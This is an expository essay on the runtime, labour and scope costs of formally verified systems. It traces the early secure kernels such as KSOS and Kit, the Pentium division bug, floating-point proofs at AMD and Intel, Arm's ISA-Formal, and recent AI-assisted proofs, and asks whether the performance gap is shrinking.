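# The performance cost of formally verified systems and whether it is shrinking

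## What verification costs and how the cost is measured

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit behaves as a precise description of it requires. A proof covers every input, whereas testing checks only some. Since the 1970s researchers have produced verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and parts of processors, and for most of that time engineers have thought of such systems as slow, expensive and short of features. Each of these complaints needs its own measurement, and each depends on what the verified system is compared with.

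### A small program and its proof

Take a function that reports whether a number x occurs in a list a whose entries stand in ascending order. The usual method, binary search, looks at the middle entry and discards the half that cannot contain x, until it finds x or has nothing left to search:

```
contains(a, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = length(a)
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
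        if a[mid] = x: return true
        if a[mid] < x: lo = mid + 1
        else: hi = mid
    return false
```

A formal specification states mathematically what a system must do or must never do. For a function that searches a list a for a value x, the specification is that, provided the list is in ascending order, the function must return true if some position i has a[i] = x, and false otherwise. This does not require a particular search method, so a left-to-right scan would satisfy it as well as a binary search.

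The proof uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that if x is in the list, its position is at least lo and less than hi. At the start, that range is the whole list. If the middle entry is smaller than x, so is everything to its left, and lo can move past the middle without excluding x. The same reasoning works for the other half. When lo meets hi, the range is empty, so x is absent and "false" is the right answer. The range shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end.

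In a machine-checked proof, a small, trusted program has checked every step of an argument like this one. People or AI write such proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. With an automatic verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer annotates the code with the specification and the loop invariant, and the tool finds most of the proof steps itself using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. This saves labour, but one must also trust the solver, and the programmer still needs skill. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that users often still have to write the annotations, which require a kind of logic that most developers have never encountered.

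For bigger systems the proof usually uses refinement, which means proving that code matches an abstract model. The model of the search function could be a mathematical set with one operation, "is x a member?". One first states how the list and the set correspond (the list holds exactly the members of the set, in ascending order), then proves that the function on the list always gives the answer the set would give. If the program also had an insert operation, one would prove that inserting into the list matches adding to the set and preserves the correspondence. After that, whatever one proves about the set also holds for the code. A program has functional correctness when the proof covers all of its behaviour against its full specification. Refinement can save a lot of work in later proofs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, found security properties of seL4,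 a small operating-system kernel, much easier to prove on the abstract model than on the code.

Without the refinement step, which proves that the code follows the model, a proof covers only the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates clusters of computers. The model kept received votes in a set, so stale votes remained, whereas the real code overwrites them. Proofs about that model therefore would not show whether ZooKeeper works.

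### What a proof rests on

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running program, including the proof checker, the hardware model, the specification and any other assumptions the proof makes. In the search function, for example, the proof may treat lo + hi as a sum of ordinary whole numbers, while the machine's numbers wrap round at a fixed size. The proof is then valid but relies on the wrong model of arithmetic, so a long enough list makes the sum overflow and the "verified" function reads from an invalid position.

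A specification can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. If it required only that x be in the list whenever the function returns true, a function that always returns false would satisfy it. Or the specification may contain a condition that nothing meets. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI tool the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to translate into Lean. The tool made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved.

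Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, had failed to check one kind of argument. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with large numbers of generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, on which the verified code depended.

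De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a theorem about a Lean version of zlib. It states that for every input under one gibibyte and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but a program that "compresses" by copying its input unchanged would also meet it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop speaking of verified software and instead name the properties that have been verified. This matters for measuring cost, because a cost figure means little unless the reader knows which properties were verified.

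### Three costs, and how they trade against each other

Runtime overhead is how much slower a verified system runs than a named unverified system on a named workload. Construction cost is the labour, money or computation needed to write the specification and proof and keep them valid as the code changes. Scope loss is the features, hardware support or generality that builders give up to make a proof possible.

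People often report construction cost as a proof-to-code ratio, a rough measure that divides lines of proof by lines of verified code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) counts around 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 of proof, a little over five to one. Dafny's post puts the ratio at eight to one. *QED at Large* (2020) describes an original development of about 35,000 lines, of which 13% is functionality and the rest is specification and proof, or nearly seven to one. The figures differ because they count different things. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) found a much lower average of 1.14 lines of specification and proof per line of ordinary code, with a range from 0.27 to 4.31. But it counted tests as ordinary code, and its programs were case studies, not a production compiler.

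Lines of proof tracked human labour fairly well. Klein and colleagues compared the size of six parts of the seL4 proof with the person-weeks each took and found a strong linear relation. They also found that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the number of distinct definitions that the statement being proved relies on. They cite a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments in which this quadratic relation held for only about 50, though proofs about software were prominent among the best fits.

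If effort does grow with the square of the specification's size, splitting a system into modules reduces the total. A specification of size s takes effort proportional to s², while k independent modules of equal size take k × (s/k)², or s²/k, so ten modules take a tenth of the effort. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) makes this case for building an operating system from small modules with narrow interfaces. The calculation omits the work of proving that the modules fit together. It also omits runtime overhead. If the hardware enforces the boundaries between modules, every message that crosses one takes processor time, which offsets part of the effort saved in construction.

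Developers can also reduce proof effort by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) relies mainly on the compiler's ordinary type checks in the memory subsystem of Theseus, an experimental operating system, and uses formal proof only where those checks fall short. This approach needed one line of proof for every 117 lines of code, whereas a fully verified page table (the structure that maps a program's memory addresses to physical ones) had needed ten lines of proof for every line of code. The paper acknowledges that the approach gives a weaker guarantee and has a larger trusted base, so the two ratios are not directly comparable as a measure of progress.

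### Where slowness comes from

A proof adds no instructions to a program, because the compiler discards it or it is kept in a separate file. A verified program can even execute fewer instructions than a comparable program. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche, a Lean proof checker that has its own machine-checked proof, executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official checker when checking all of Lean's mathematical library.

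When a verified system is slow, the cause is usually a choice that made the proof possible or easier. The builders may choose a simpler design, such as a left-to-right scan instead of binary search. The scan is easier to prove correct, but on a million entries it can need a million comparisons where binary search needs about 20. They may leave out optimisations, such as processor instructions that compare several entries at once, because each would need its own proof. They may also add run-time checks for facts they have not proved. If nobody has proved that the list is always sorted, the function can check the order on every call, but this takes up to 999,999 comparisons for a million entries and eliminates the speed advantage of binary search.

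In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had an AI coding agent write three standard compiler optimisations in two ways. In one version, the agent proved the optimisation correct. In the other, it left the optimisation unproved, and a verified checker examined each result and rejected any that it could not confirm. Checking each output of an unverified tool in this way is called translation validation.

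The agent repeatedly simplified the proved versions to make them easier to prove. It used lists where hash tables would have been faster, and a search whose time grew with the square of the program's length. One optimisation at first handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. Others were skipped whenever a run-time test failed. Rinard had the agent undo most of these choices, and it had to repair the proof after each change. A better algorithm made one analysis typically 137 times faster, but the agent still kept an extra pass through the program because the proof needed it, although it did nothing for correctness. Rinard thinks that enough further work could bring the proved versions close to the speed of the unproved ones. If so, much of the slowness in that experiment is due to development and proof work that nobody has done yet.

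Verifying existing code avoids both the simpler design and the missing optimisations, because engineers made those choices before anyone considered a proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for the unmodified machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. If the code lacks a run-time check that the property depends on, however, someone has to add the check or prove a weaker property.

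Verifying software after it is written can leave its speed unchanged, but the guarantee may not cover all of the software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs cover chosen entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. The Signal proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the entire library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

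### From one part to the whole system

A verified component rarely makes up an entire system, so its own slowdown can be a poor guide to what users notice. Let f be the share of running time that the original system spends in the part that a verified version will replace, and let r be the verified part's running time relative to the original part. Set the original total to 1. The untouched code still takes 1 − f and the verified part takes f × r, so the relative running time of the whole is

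S = (1 − f) + fr = 1 + f(r − 1).

Suppose the verified component takes 30% longer, so r = 1.3. If the system spends 5% of its time in that component, S = 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.015, and the whole system runs 1.5% slower. If it spends 60% of its time in the same component, S = 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.18, and the whole system runs 18% slower.

The formula also works backwards, and this is where it is most useful to a reader of benchmarks. An overall slowdown of 1.5% is what one would see from a component that is 30% slower and accounts for 5% of the time. One would see the same from a component that takes two and a half times as long and accounts for 1%. A headline figure for the whole system therefore reveals little about the verified part unless f comes with it, and f changes with the workload. (The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. Where they run in parallel or compete for memory,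 measurement has to replace arithmetic.)

### The choice of rival

Runtime overhead is measured against an unverified program, and the choice of that program can determine the result. Rinard's experiment used Axon, a verified compiler for a small language inspired by Fortran. On a standard set of numerical programs, Axon's code runs more than five times as fast, on average, with all its optimisations on as with them off. The optimised code is also faster than code from gfortran, a mature unverified Fortran compiler, on all but three of the programs when gfortran's optimisations are off. With gfortran at -O2, a normal setting for finished software, Axon's code takes 2.18 times as long on average. Only this last comparison resembles the choice a programmer would face, and even it slightly favours Axon, because gfortran handles a full language while Axon's has little beyond numbers, truth values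 and one-dimensional arrays.

Within the experiment, the measured cost also depends on whether the time spent checking the unproved version's results is counted. On one short hydrodynamics program, the proved version of an optimisation took about 59 times as long as the unproved version. But the unproved version gives no guarantee without a certificate, the evidence that the verified checker needs. With the time to produce and check the certificate included, the proved version was 42% faster. On a larger hydrodynamics program, the proved version took about 166 times as long as the unproved optimisation alone, and nearly 10 times as long with the certificate work included.

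The system used for comparison may do more than the verified one, in which case part of the performance gap reflects the verified system's narrower scope. It may also have had decades of tuning, which has nothing to do with whether it has a proof. The people who built the verified system generally choose both the comparison system and the workload, though not necessarily in bad faith. Research groups often compare their work with the previous verified system, which is a sensible way to measure progress in the field but shows very little about how much verification slows a system down.

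### What would count as a shrinking gap

The gap has shrunk if the same guarantee over the same features costs less than it used to, relative to the same kind of unverified alternative. For speed, showing this requires measurements at two dates, each against the unverified system people would use at that date. A verified system that has become 20% faster is further behind if the unverified system has become 40% faster. The best evidence would be separate measurements of r and f, on workloads chosen by someone other than the builders.

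The cost of building a verified system is harder to track over time, because lines of proof were a fair measure of labour only while people wrote them, and AI can now write them. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents generated about 6.5 million lines for the Signal proofs, but you can infer almost nothing from that count about how many weeks anyone spent. More informative measures are person-hours, computing bills and the size of the specification that humans had to review (about 26,000 lines in that project, together with the model of the processor).

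One also has to decide whether to measure the effort of verification in absolute terms or relative to unverified work. Rinard's agent needed between six and ten hours of active time for each proved optimisation, which is very little in a field where whole verified compilers have taken person-years. That was still roughly ten times what the same agent needed for the unproved versions, or about four times if one includes the work on the unproved versions' shared checker. AI speeds up ordinary programming too, so the time needed for a proof can fall sharply while the ratio between verified and unverified work hardly changes. The comparison should also include maintenance, because even small changes to a proved optimisation in the same experiment led to further repairs to its proof, which a measurement taken at release would miss.

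## The first verified kernels, 1973–1995

By the early 1970s, US defence agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but existing operating systems could not keep their data separate. According to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981), teams that tried to break into these systems always succeeded. The agencies therefore bought separate machines for secret work, or lost hours each day purging a machine before the next group could use it.

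Proof looked promising, but operating systems were too big to prove correct. A task force that the Department of Defense set up in 1967 had already named their complexity as an obstacle, as Schaefer recounts in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The proposed solution was the security kernel, a small program that checks every access to data, so that only the kernel needs a proof. Most projects aimed to prove that their kernel enforced two rules. A program may read only information at or below its own security level, and it may write only to files at or above that level. The second rule stops a program that holds secret data from copying it into an unclassified file.

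### What four projects proved

The research institute SRI began designing the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The design had 17 layers, from the hardware up to the programs a user sees, each with a formal specification. Every operation required a capability, an unforgeable ticket that names an object and lists what its holder may do with it. Despite the system's name, the team carried out only some simple illustrative proofs. Two of the designers later wrote in *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003) that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system.

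It was not a running system either, so it has no measured slowdown. Neumann and Feiertag argue that its many layers need not have made it slow. They planned to build the bottom seven in hardware, and an operation in layer 12 could then have run as a single hardware instruction once the system had set up the process and its links. Nobody tested this. Landwehr (1981) reports in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a survey for the US Navy, that a follow-on contract awarded to Ford Aerospace in 1980 ended in May 1981, during the design phase.

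UCLA Secure Unix got as far as working code. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded the system, which ran on the PDP-11 minicomputer. *Secure Distributed Processing Systems* (Popek, 1978) puts the basic kernel at about 760 lines of Pascal, plus roughly 600 for input and output, all of which the group intended to prove. The proof tools of the time could not handle parallel programs, so each kernel call had to run without interruption. The designers kept every call to about a millisecond so that devices would not wait long. They also removed pointers from the programming language and gave the kernel a fixed set of reusable processes.

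In 1978 Popek reported no significant performance penalty, though his group had not finished moving the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to where it would run fastest. Three years later Landwehr described the prototype as very slow but gave no slowdown ratio. By then the group claimed to have verified 35 to 40% of the kernel code, and presented this as evidence that it could verify the rest given enough resources. Even a complete proof would have left out the policy manager, a separate program that decided who could open which file.

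The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was the most serious attempt at a usable product. Ford Aerospace set out to build a provably secure replacement for Unix that would run existing Unix programs and be at least half as fast. The company concluded that the delivered system appeared to be about ten times slower than Unix, although the kernel alone took only about 1.5 times as long for equivalent functions.

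The proofs covered part of the design. One program generated about 1,800 candidate theorems from the specification of the kernel's interface, each relating the security level of a process to the level of the data it touched. A prover then processed them overnight without human help. This revealed several subtle security flaws in a specification that people had already worked on carefully, and Ford Aerospace considered the tools a major success. Posting as jbn (1985) in *Unix (In)Security*, John Nagle, who wrote the file system, called the exercise interesting but not too useful in practice. The team verified one version of the kernel specification, then changed it and never verified the version that matched the delivered system. The only code proof was a small sample from a greatly simplified part of the kernel. The government ended the contract in December 1980.

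To build KVM/370, the System Development Corporation (SDC), a defence contractor, put a security kernel underneath VM/370, an IBM system that divides one mainframe into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Users at different security levels could work in different virtual machines. Landwehr lists the top-level specification as verified, but none of the code, and gives an early indication that KVM/370 ran at about half the speed of ordinary VM/370 on the same hardware. This is the most direct comparison of the four, because the unverified system is the same one without the kernel.

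### Why they were slow

KSOS's two figures show that the kernel can account for a factor of 1.5 at most, so a further factor of more than six must have come from outside it. The most likely source is the emulator, the layer that made KSOS look like Unix to existing programs. A single Unix call could require work in both the emulator and the kernel, and Landwehr notes that the emulator ended up duplicating kernel functions. Splitting the work between them also left fewer chances to optimise disk use.

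I think verification was partly responsible for the emulator's slowness. Nobody planned to prove the emulator correct, but it was there because the kernel had to stay small enough to prove.

Switching between protected components also slowed these systems, because the processor had to save one component's state and load the other's, which the PDP-11 did slowly. To reduce switching, Ford Aerospace put more functions into the kernel than earlier designs had, which left more code to verify. UCLA's separate scheduler doubled the number of times the system had to start a process, so Popek planned to run the scheduler in the processor's privileged mode to avoid most of the saving and loading.

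The programming language made performance worse. Ford Aerospace chose Modula because it was simple, which suits proofs. But Modula had no pointers, so the kernel needed extra instructions to calculate positions in arrays. The language also encouraged programmers to reach data through procedure calls, which had more overhead than direct access. The compiled kernel was much larger than expected. It had to fit into 64 kilobytes, and jbn recalls that the team managed this only by removing all the speed optimisations. The team considered using the memory hardware to support a larger kernel, but rejected the idea because it might introduce security bugs.

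Nagle's post gives the overall speed of KSOS as about 25% of that of PWB/UNIX, a version of Unix for programmers, which is a slowdown by a factor of four rather than ten. Neither figure comes with a workload, so it is hard to say which is the better guide. Nagle also estimated that KSOS would have run at about half the speed of Unix on a machine without the 64-kilobyte limit. This is an engineer's guess, but it is close to the KVM/370 figure. Some of the remaining gap probably existed because Unix had been tuned for years and KSOS had not.

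Other projects got better results by dropping the emulator. SDC adapted the UCLA kernel for communications work and ran the application directly on it, with performance that seemed satisfactory in early tests. Compilation took about five hours with the language tools, which were chosen because the contract called for "verifiable" code. The KSOS kernel stayed in use at another contractor, Logicon, as the base for a special-purpose application, again without the emulator. These kernels were fast enough for narrow jobs, but they no longer provided the secure system for running users' existing programs that the defence agencies had first asked for.

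### Kit, a complete proof of a very small kernel

None of these projects completed a proof of its kernel's code. William Bevier completed one for Kit, a kernel of about 300 lines of machine language, with sponsorship from ARPA's successor, DARPA (Bevier, *Kit*, technical report, 1988). *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) calls Kit the first operating-system kernel whose program was directly verified. Bevier defined both the program and an abstract specification in the logic of the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, then used the prover to show, among other things, that the kernel keeps tasks isolated from one another.

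Kit could share the processor among a fixed set of tasks, pass messages between them and communicate with terminals. It had no file system or virtual memory, and it could not create new tasks. It was written in the machine language of an imaginary computer, which Bevier also defined in the prover's logic, so there was no ordinary kernel to compare its speed with. Kit showed that a complete proof was possible, though for a kernel that lacked nearly all the features that make an operating system useful.

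### The VAX security kernel

By then the Defense Department had turned its experience into rules for buyers, known as the Orange Book. The book, which reached its final draft in August 1983, sorted secure systems into classes, the highest of which was A1. An A1 system needed a formal specification of its top-level design and a proof that this design obeyed the security policy. An informal argument was enough to connect the design to the code, so A1 required much less than Bevier's proof of Kit.

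Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the maker of the PDP-11, aimed for A1 with a security kernel for its newer VAX computers. Like KVM/370, the kernel divided the machine into virtual machines. Each could run one of DEC's standard operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32 (a version of Unix), with its usual applications, so the kernel did not need a Unix emulator like the one that had slowed KSOS. DEC's engineers paid a lot of attention to performance and adapted the processor's microcode (its lowest level of built-in instructions) as well as the software. Eventually they did all the kernel's development in virtual machines running on the kernel itself. It was therefore probably fast enough for daily work, but this does not show how fast VMS ran on it compared with a bare VAX.

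DEC cancelled the product in 1990, before putting it on general sale, mainly for commercial reasons. Few customers outside government wanted to pay for A1 security, and US export controls made such a system hard to sell abroad. Development to A1 standards was also slow, which is a serious problem for a company whose hardware and operating systems keep changing. Construction cost and the small market mattered more than runtime overhead. KSOS, by contrast, missed its speed target badly, although it also ran out of time and money for testing.

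### Could program proofs scale or persuade?

While these projects were under way, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was misconceived. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they argued, because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs are long, dull and of interest to few people, so they would not get this scrutiny and there would not be the usual grounds for believing them.

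They also doubted that proofs would scale. A proof of a short algorithm reveals little about a large system, whose specification may be as long and intricate as its code. Real systems are full of special cases and keep changing, and a small change can invalidate a proof. Automatic verifiers did not reassure them, because a report of success gives people no insight into why the program works, and the verifier may itself contain errors.

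Edsger Dijkstra attacked an earlier version of the essay as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, to keep both manageable, instead of trying to prove a finished program. Other critics objected that whether a theorem follows from its axioms does not depend on how many people it persuades. The security kernel was a practical reply to the argument that large systems are too hard to prove, since only a small system containing what mattered would need to be proved.

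With machine checking, people no longer had to read a proof to have good reason to believe it. KSOS's prover found real flaws without anyone having to read 1,800 theorems a night. People still have to trust the checker, but one checker serves many proofs, and its users have reason to examine it and report its mistakes. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described can therefore apply to the checker, even if it is never applied to the individual proofs.

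Verification cannot settle whether the specification is right, and experience with the early kernels supported this argument. Landwehr found that the main security benefit of formal specifications seemed to come from people reading them and spotting flaws. KSOS also bore out the worry that verification would not keep up with changes to the software. Ford Aerospace ended up with several descriptions of each module, generally no two of which agreed, and a verified specification that no longer described the delivered kernel.

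The evidence up to 1995 supported the critics on the question of scale. Kit had a complete proof but did very little, while the systems that did more had proofs only of their designs or of parts of their code. The first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code was seL4, in 2009.

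## Hardware proofs since the Pentium bug of 1994

Processors had complete proofs before operating-system kernels did. In 1985, three years before Bevier's report on the Kit kernel, Warren Hunt used the same Boyer–Moore prover to verify a small processor called the FM8501. The proof showed that the circuit correctly carried out its instruction set, the list of operations available to programs. But the project's way of modelling hardware was inadequate for industrial design, according to the bookseller Powell's description of Hunt's book. The circuit existed only as functions in the prover's logic, not as a parts list that a manufacturer could use.

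The next processor, the FM9001, did have a netlist, which lists every gate on the chip and the connections between them. *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* (Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann, 1994) describes a proof that, for any starting state and any number of instructions, simulating this netlist for enough clock cycles leaves the same registers, flags and memory as executing those instructions one by one. The theorem assumes that nobody resets, pauses or tests the chip in the meantime. LSI Logic manufactured the chip from a translation of the netlist in 1991, and more than two years of testing found no flaws.

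The FM9001 ran at 25 MHz, the same clock speed as Intel's 486 processor at its launch in 1989. However, each FM9001 instruction took several clock cycles, whereas the 486 could finish many of its instructions in one. The FM9001 also had no instructions for multiplication, division or floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions and very large or small numbers).

The British Ministry of Defence's VIPER processor was intended for safety-critical equipment, and its promoters described it as proved correct. MacKenzie, in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), cites two proofs by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University. One linked the specification to a more detailed account of how the processor works, and the other concerned the block model, a plan of the chip's main components. Neither proof extended to the logic gates. Brock and Hunt reviewed the work in 1990 and used the words "partial verification"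 in their report's title. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry over its claims but went into liquidation before a court could rule. The case centred on people taking a proof of some properties of a model as a proof of the whole product, a problem Keles would later raise about "verified software".

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as the 486 because it produced two bits of the answer per step instead of one. At each step, it looked up the leading bits of the remainder p and the divisor d in a table to choose a digit q, which could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. It then subtracted q × d from p and multiplied the result by 4 to get the next remainder. The digit did not have to be exact, because a negative digit in the next step could correct one that was slightly too large.

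The method relies on the invariant that p/d always lies between −8/3 and 8/3. Subtracting a suitable digit q from p/d gives a value between −2/3 and 2/3, and multiplying by 4 restores the original range. In the faulty chips, five table entries contained 0 when they should have contained 2. If p/d is close to 8/3 and the chip reads one of these entries, it subtracts nothing, so the next value is close to 32/3 and later digits cannot repair the error.

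*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the Pentium's division table from the pattern of transistors on the chip. Intel had blamed a faulty script for omitting five entries. The reconstruction shows that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition left out 16 entries, though 11 of the omissions had no effect. Intel's own tests found the problem in May 1994, but the company considered it trivial because only about one in nine billion values triggered it. That October, Professor Nicely, a mathematician, noticed wrong results in some calculations with prime numbers. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed in December to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

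The corrected table used 74 rows of circuitry, down from 112 in the faulty one. Intel could keep its fast division method and had only lacked a way to be sure that the table was right. According to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), management said that such an error must never happen again, and in 1996 Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit.

### How to verify a floating-point unit

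Floating-point arithmetic suits proof because it has a short, precise specification that the whole industry accepts. The standard, IEEE 754, requires each basic operation to give the result one would get by calculating with infinite precision and then rounding. For multiplication, the theorem to prove is

result = round(a × b),

for every pair of inputs and every permitted way of rounding. Testing cannot cover this. Two 80-bit inputs have 2^160 possible combinations.

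One method uses a theorem prover to check a mathematical argument about the algorithm. In 1995, before AMD manufactured its K5 processor, the company paid for a proof of the K5's division program in ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore prover. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, describe the 32-line program and the proof. The program looks up a rough value s for 1/d, then improves it twice by replacing s with s(2 − sd). If s = (1 − e)/d, so that e is the relative error, then

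s(2 − sd) = (1 − e)(1 + e)/d = (1 − e²)/d.

Each improvement therefore squares the error, apart from the error that rounding adds. The proof shows that the final relative error, including rounding, is below 2^−28. The program uses the resulting approximation to find the quotient in four parts, and the proof shows that every intermediate remainder is exact and that the final sum rounds correctly.

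This proof assumed that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounder worked. It also left out special inputs such as infinities, which AMD tested exhaustively instead. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* (Russinoff, 1998) extended the proof to the register-transfer level for a later AMD processor, the K7. That level describes what the chip's registers and logic do in each clock cycle. The work needed about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, and it exposed two design flaws that some 80 million tests had missed.

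Intel mostly uses symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds zeros and ones into a model of the circuit, while a symbolic simulator feeds in variables. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, its output is the expression "a and b", which then becomes an input to the next gate. The tool then compares the expression for each of the circuit's outputs with the specification. If the two agree for all values of the variables, a single simulation has covered every possible input.

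When the expressions become too large to store, engineers split the problem into cases or mark irrelevant signals as "unknown" so that the tool need not track them. The proofs for most of Intel's operations need little of this, but engineers have to divide those for multiplication and division into stages.

The proof also has to cover the design that the company will manufacture. Russinoff's K7 model came from a C program written for early testing, so the proof could have missed a mistake in the actual design files. AMD later built a tool that translates those files mechanically into ACL2 (Russinoff, *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover*). Seidel (2011) verified a floating-point multiplier with all the bit-level detail of the production design. Other tools check that the circuit diagrams match the register-transfer description. The proof does not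 cover manufacturing defects, so chips still need testing.

### Why the finished chip is no slower

Intel's verifiers work with the design they are given. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), write that formal verification often has little influence on design decisions. They describe circuit code so heavily optimised that it is often "almost wrong". The proof adds no runtime overhead (r = 1 in the notation used earlier) because the chip is the same with or without it.

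Designing a chip to run faster or use less power makes it harder to verify. The Core i7, for example, saves power by switching off the clock in idle parts of the circuit. Intel therefore had to prove facts that would have held automatically if the clock were always running, and the invariant for the part it verified grew to about 800 conditions. Intel kept the power savings and did the extra verification work.

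A proof can reduce the hardware a design needs. Russinoff did his analysis partly to find the narrowest multiplier that would still give correctly rounded division and square roots. Without such an analysis, a cautious designer might make the multiplier wider than necessary.

### What the proofs cost in labour

The Core i7 project gives the best published comparison with ordinary testing. It covered the execution cluster, the part of each core that does the calculations for more than 2,700 internal operations. Intel dropped its usual random tests, which are designed to cover every interesting case, but kept some early simulation and tests of the full chip. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say the team was about the size of a testing team, or perhaps slightly larger. Rerunning the proofs took a fraction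 of the computing that simulation would have needed.

A typical new Intel design at that time needed more than 500 engineers for two to three years, so twenty person-years would be at most about 2% of the total effort. But the project could reuse code and methods from earlier Intel proofs, so a company starting from scratch would have needed more time.

The proofs worked better than testing did elsewhere on the chip. Three bugs reached manufactured silicon, fewer than for any other cluster, and full-chip tests caught two more that the proofs had missed. Of these five, three came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time.

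Kaivola and colleagues also explain why many companies had seen little return from formal verification. If a company tests a design thoroughly and then adds proofs, the tests find most of the bugs and the proofs look like an expensive way to find the last few. Proofs give a better return when they replace the tests, because the company no longer pays for both. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive proofs of execution engines had by then been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

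Centaur Technology, a much smaller maker of x86 processors, shows that formal verification does not require Intel's budget. In 2007 it challenged Hunt to verify a floating-point adder with 33,700 lines of design code and 432,322 transistors. *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hunt and a graduate student took about nine months, including the time to build the tools, and found a bug in 80-bit addition. By 2016 Centaur had three full-time verification staff and a couple of interns. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) had already concluded that smaller companies could afford such a team. The team reran all its proofs every night so that it could find a bug on the day a designer introduced it, though the proofs covered only parts of the processor.

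Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones, chose wider coverage and a weaker guarantee. Its method, ISA-Formal, automatically converts Arm's official instruction manuals into a specification, then checks a processor's behaviour against it for every sequence of instructions up to some length. This bounded checking can miss bugs that appear only in longer sequences. Arm also leaves the internals of the floating-point and memory units to other methods.

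In *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016) applied ISA-Formal to eight processors and found bugs in all of them. One bug appeared only after a particular sequence of five instructions, and ISA-Formal found it in two minutes. Ordinary tests would probably have found it only late in development, if at all. Most processors needed about 2,500 lines of new supporting code, which is little compared with an instruction manual of more than 2,500 pages. Arm preferred ISA-Formal to theorem proving because it was hard to hire enough theorem-proving experts.

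### Processors designed for proof

Unlike Intel's engineers, designers who use Kami, a framework that MIT researchers published in 2017, write the hardware inside the proof assistant Rocq and prove each module correct before combining them. Kami's main example is a multicore processor for RISC-V, a free instruction set, and the proof covers the caches that keep memory consistent across the cores. The compiler that turns the design into a circuit is unverified, so it belongs to the trusted base.

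This is a much broader guarantee than a proof of one arithmetic unit, but the cores are simple. They execute instructions in order, whereas the fastest processors start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. They will usually be slower than a laptop processor with or without a proof. A fair test of the proof's effect would compare the speed and circuit area of a Kami core with those of an unverified open core that has a similar pipeline and caches.

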